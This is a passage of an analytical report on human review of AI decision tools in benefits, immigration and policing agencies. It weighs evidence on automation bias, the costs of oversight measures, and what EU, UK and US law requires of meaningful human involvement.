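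Becker and colleagues report that laboratory attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Making them wait before they answered did not solve this problem, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. A minimum review time is therefore a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can open a payslip and do other work until the time has passed.

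Setting a target for overrides is worse. Suppose managers tell office A to increase its overrides from 30 to 50. If the extra 20 are as accurate as the first 30, they correct about seven errors and create about 13. Managers would do better to use the logs to choose which reviewers' claims to audit in larger numbers.

### Having to justify a decision

Polish job-centre counsellors had to give a reason only when they changed the software's output. Under equal reason-giving, a reviewer gives a short reason for accepting or overriding it. If the agency also checked acceptances and overrides at the same rate, a counsellor would save time by overriding any output that was more likely wrong than right, however few decisions supervisors checked. In the earlier calculation, an output had to be 92 percent likely to be wrong before overriding it saved time.

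No experiment described here has tested equal reason-giving, so the case for it rests on studies of accountability, the expectation of having to answer for a decision. Accountability reduced automation bias in the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment, in which 52 students identified combat targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

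In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. An agency that tells staff they are accountable may not change how accountable they feel.

The closest test in public administration is a follow-up to the Dutch school-board experiments. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to repeat the earlier task while making a random group of participants accountable before they decided. They expected this to reduce selective adherence. Their conference abstract reports no results, so it is not evidence that accountability works.

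A reviewer who has to give written reasons can paste "evidence supports the recommendation" into every claim, or copy the tool's rationale, without checking the file. The review form should instead ask for details from the file, such as the claimant's monthly income and the date of the payslip that shows it. Assuming each entry takes one minute, 1,000 entries would take about 17 hours.

Ordering people to check seems to achieve little. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka varied the instructions for the simulated flight task. Students told they must verify every directive did not make significantly fewer errors than those told they could, and adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference. A third group, taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary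 instructions. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because people have nothing to verify when an alert is missing.

### Caseloads and teams

A caseload limit gives reviewers time to check and may keep them from tiring. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study that used fake threats to track how well airport screeners detected them over a shift. When the workload was high, the share they found dropped by 2 percent after ten minutes and then fell faster. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

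Deciding claims involves more varied work than watching X-ray images, so an agency should not copy those times. It can use the same method, comparing how often reviewers catch planted claims early and late in the day, or in weeks with different caseloads. An extra five minutes per claim would add about 83 hours of work per 1,000 claims. If the agency does not hire more staff, claimants will wait longer, and reviewers under pressure may use the extra minutes to catch up on other work.

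Working in a team gives a reviewer a colleague who can object, as in the child protection meetings. But people often try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people trying to spot brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In her own second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were less free to help than a colleague in a meeting would be.

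Having a second reviewer spend 20 minutes on every claim would take 333 hours, twice the time the tool saves. An agency would have time for this only on difficult or high-stakes claims. It might reduce loafing by giving the second reviewer a separate job, such as looking for evidence against the output.

### Withholding the output from the decision-maker

An agency can let one official use the AI output to select claims or gather evidence, and have a second official decide without seeing that output, as Canada's immigration department does with its fraud tool. The second official then has no number to anchor on or recommendation to accept.

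Withholding a useful output can also make decisions worse. In the Colorado trial, child protection teams seem to have chosen better when they could see the score. The separation can also fail, because a first official who writes "income appears too high" in the notes passes on the tool's conclusion without mentioning the tool. And if the second official needs the full 30 minutes, the tool saves no time unless it also speeds up an earlier step. The measure therefore works better for flags that select cases than for outputs that propose an answer.

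### Feedback from appeals

Successful appeals are a cheap way to show reviewers their mistakes, but they mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because people seldom appeal against awards they should not have received. Suppose half of office A's 60 errors are wrongful refusals and a fifth of those claimants appeal successfully. The reviewers then hear about only six errors, all of them wrongful refusals.

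One-sided feedback can make people overcorrect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, reports that when Kunar and colleagues gave people exaggerated feedback about missed cancers in a simulated breast-screening task, they became too ready to report a cancer. Reviewers who hear only about wrongful refusals may similarly start to approve doubtful claims. An agency that considers wrongful refusals much more harmful than wrongful approvals might welcome some of that shift. Otherwise it should present appeals together with audit results, which reveal both kinds of error. It should also leave out appeals that succeeded on new evidence, because the reviewer could not have known about it.

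### What three packages would cost

The table estimates the cost of three packages for 1,000 claims. All the times in it are assumptions, including the 167 hours saved, and an agency would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Staff hours per 1,000 claims (assumed) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 blind second decisions, 30 minutes each | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Supervisor's check of the logs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
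| Feedback session for ten reviewers, 30 minutes each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 planted claims, 40 minutes to prepare and 20 to review | – | 40 | 40 |
| A one-minute reason for every decision | – | 17 | 17 |
| Five extra minutes for every claim | – | – | 83 |
| **Total** | **34** | **91** | **174** |
| Share of the 167 saved hours | 20% | 54% | 104% |

With the light package, the agency keeps four-fifths of the time saved by the tool but has no usable estimate of the catch rate. With the medium package, it gets that estimate and still saves 76 hours. With the heavy package, it spends slightly more time than it would without the tool, so it would need to show that decisions had improved. The table leaves out the cost of building the software that blocks planted claims, which could be large.

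If staff time costs £30 an hour and an uncorrected error does £1,000 of harm, as in earlier examples, the packages cost about £1,000, £2,700 and £5,200. To pay for themselves, they would have to prevent at least two, three and six of office A's 60 errors. Those are modest targets, but the studies above do not show how many errors any package would prevent in a benefits office. Office A's reviewers also leave more errors than the tool would make alone, so measuring their performance might first show that the review needs redesigning.

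Measuring reviewers takes a smaller share of the saved time in larger offices. Forty planted claims give about the same precision whether an office handles 1,000 claims or 10,000, but they use 24 percent of the saved time in the smaller office and 2.4 percent in the larger one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) makes a similar point about audits of AI systems, whose results an agency can often reuse across many decisions. Written reasons and extra review minutes add time to every claim, so in this example they would take 60 percent of the saved time at any volume. A large agency could therefore measure its reviewers first, then add these requirements only for the kinds of claim where reviewers miss the most errors.

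## What does the law ask of the reviewer, and can a duty to review work?

The main rules in the EU, the UK and the United States require a person to take part in certain decisions, and some require that person's involvement to be meaningful. None of them sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and an agency that plants errors in claims to test its reviewers does so by choice.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

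The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess benefit or asylum claims. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Providers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

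These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses covered here, partly because technical standards were late. If a public authority's system is in use before then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. An agency that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

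Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it gives the duty of awareness to the provider, although the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of the bias. For example, a software company cannot lengthen a five-minute interview in a job centre. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but that rule does not mention automation bias. They argue that it should cover the bias anyway.

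Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will simply add a notice about automation bias, which would probably do little to help reviewers recognise wrong outputs. They therefore read Article 14's demand for "effective" oversight as requiring measures that work.

That reading would be difficult to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs such as implausibly short review times. An agency that planted errors to test its reviewers would have much better evidence, but Article 14 does not require this.

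The article could also encourage too many overrides. A provider that wants to avoid blame for automation bias has reason to make reviewers doubt the output, while the agency and its claimants bear the consequences of false overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error so that people would still make the decisions.

Article 14 specifies how much checking is required in only one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

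### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. On a literal reading, an agency could avoid the article by having an official sign each decision.

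The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A different ruling would have left a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

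The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score. But the court set no percentage, so an agency cannot tell exactly how much influence a score may have before Article 22 applies.

British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after the UK left the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way has had to tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act permits more automation than the old law, but it keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

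Regulators had already tried to explain "meaningful" under the earlier law. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) quotes the UK data protection regulator's 2020 guidance that a decision does not escape the rules just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The regulator and its EU counterparts expected reviewers to weigh an output against all other available information, and to have the authority and competence to override it.

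According to Green, both also warned that a decision might count as solely automated if reviewers agreed with the algorithm too often. This is a poor test because a high agreement rate may mean the tool is accurate. An agency could also lower the rate by having staff override outputs at random, which would only harm claimants.

### How a reviewer can change the rules that apply

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and a chance to appeal (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies reported 3,611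 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, according to figures cited by Caputo.

In all these systems of rules, human involvement can help an agency to argue that the stricter requirements do not apply.

| Rules | When the stricter requirements apply | What an agency can argue |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or someone draws strongly on an automated score | An official weighs the score against other evidence |
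| UK data protection law | Nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision | An official's review is meaningful |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | An official relies mainly on other evidence |
| EU AI Act | The system is on the high-risk list and can materially influence the decision | The tool only prepares the file for an official |

The AI Act's exemption does not cover systems that profile people. In other cases, an agency has an incentive to add a reviewer even if the reviewer will catch few errors. The incentive is strongest where signing off takes little work and lets the agency avoid burdensome safeguards.

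The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used the "principal basis" argument for several immigration enforcement tools. These tools were presumed high-impact under the memorandum, but according to Froude, DHS classed them otherwise because it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions. One is a surveillance tower that scans the border, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it has been trained to recognise.

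Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The department's argument is reasonable for false alarms, since an agent who arrives can see whether anyone is there. But sending armed agents to a place can itself affect someone's rights, and that decision rests largely on the alert. The agents also have no alert to review when the tower misses a person.

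Froude goes further and argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. Even if that is true, an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. An agency could measure the influence by withholding the output in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County bail trial did. If decisions matched the output far more often when officials could see it, the agency would find it hard to deny that the output was a principal basis.

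### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

The UK Home Office defends its asylum tools in a similar way. It says that the tools, which summarise interviews and search policy, "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". It has also declined to tell claimants about the summary tool, on the grounds that officials must still review the full transcript.

Three barristers question this defence in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). They accept there would be no legal problem if officials properly considered all the original material. But they doubt officials do, because they find it hard to see how a summary could save time if an official had to read the whole transcript to check it. An official who relied on a summary that left out an important fact could make an unlawful decision by failing to consider relevant evidence.

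Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because the pilot did not record which pages people read. The barristers want technical measures that make officials view the original material, and a log of each step they take. Such a log could show that an official never opened the transcript, though opening it would not prove that the official read it carefully.

The barristers also argue that fairness requires the department to tell claimants about the AI and show them the summary. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes them as saying the claimant is "well-placed to correct" a summary of their own account. This safeguard would not depend on whether the official's review was meaningful.

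Barristers wrote the opinion for a campaign group using only public information, and it is not a court ruling. They assumed that the policy search tool, like the summary tool, did not link to its sources, although pilot users had been able to follow the search tool's references.

### The duty to inquire

A reviewer who signs without understanding the tool can also be challenged in British public law under the "Tameside duty", the principle that a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. The name comes from a 1976 case in which the UK's highest court ruled against the education secretary in a dispute with Tameside council about school reform.

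The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the principle to AI, saying that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where important data behind it came from or how good they are. In the blood-pressure claim, for example, a reviewing specialist who did not know that the software could miss a reading taken on the same day would have little reason to look for one, and so might not inquire far enough.

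It would be more useful for the official to know which records the tool searches, how often it is wrong and what kinds of error it makes than to understand its code, which is not necessary. A caseworker cannot work out a tool's error rate from one file, so much of this duty has to fall on the agency. The barristers argue that before adopting the asylum tools, the Home Office had to measure the tools' errors, their effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination, and consider alternatives, and that it would then have to keep monitoring them.

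In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that equality law required South Wales Police to investigate whether its software might be biased by race or sex, even though officers checked each match before acting on it. The court recognised those checks as a safeguard but did not accept them as a substitute for investigating the software. The ruling concerned the equality duty, but the same objection applies to an agency that relies on reviewers to catch faults it has never looked for.

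The Tameside duty is a limited safeguard because courts normally let an authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if its choice was unreasonable. The barristers argue for a stricter standard in asylum cases because a mistake can expose someone to persecution. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case that suggests a more demanding duty for some immigration detention decisions, so courts may expect more where liberty is at stake.

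A claimant can use the duty only after learning that the agency relied on a tool, and by then the decision may have done harm. The law may change. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, has included automated decisions by public bodies in its latest programme.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a reviewer can do the job. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that little evidence supported this assumption. Twenty of the documents restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion and seven called for meaningful oversight.

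Green argues that agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Judging whether a prediction is wrong can be harder than making one. Studies suggest that reviewers who have the authority to override an output often use it badly. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

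Green's second claim is that ineffective review can do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and that it has no purpose if it cannot change any.

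Human review can also shift blame away from the people who chose the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible for putting such an unreliable system into use.

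Green proposes that agencies prove oversight works before they deploy a tool. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all. It would then test how people use the tool, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and monitoring would continue after deployment.

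Office A in the earlier example would fail such a test, because its reviewers left more errors than the tool would have made alone. Office B's reviewers improved on the tool, but the office would still have to show that its staff made better decisions with the tool than without it.

### Replies to Green

Green could be too pessimistic about what reviewers can do. He cites the call workers in Allegheny County who avoided many of their tool's errors, but treats them as an exception. The later Colorado trial found signs that child protection teams made better choices when they could see a risk score. Green himself calls the potential of better-designed oversight "an open empirical question". The evidence supports his claim that review often fails, but not the stronger claim that people cannot do it.

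This reply is compatible with his proposal, because the Colorado trial produced the kind of evidence he wants agencies to have. But no laboratory test could have shown whether the tool affected children's injuries, so a rule requiring proof before deployment would need to allow carefully controlled trials on real cases.

Another reply is that review has value even when it adds no accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may want someone to listen to their circumstances, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. A study that counts only errors would miss this value. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on oversight concentrates on the operator, but that it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

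The argument from dignity supports having a reviewer whom the claimant can reach and persuade, but gives little support for an unseen official who approves the output in seconds. Telling claimants that a person had considered their case would not be kind if that person had only clicked a button.

A right to contest a decision cannot replace checking it beforehand either. Green points out that this right puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know how to object. When Michigan re-examined fraud findings that its program had made alone and nobody had appealed, it reversed about 34,000 of them. Only a better program or a proper check before the agency acted could have spared those people the accusation.

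Caputo proposes that US courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. Agencies would then gain legal protection by testing their tools rather than by having an official sign off on the outputs. A significant change to a model could trigger a new legal process. To address automation bias, the audit would also have to test the reviewers, because they can miss most of a tool's errors even when the tool is accurate.
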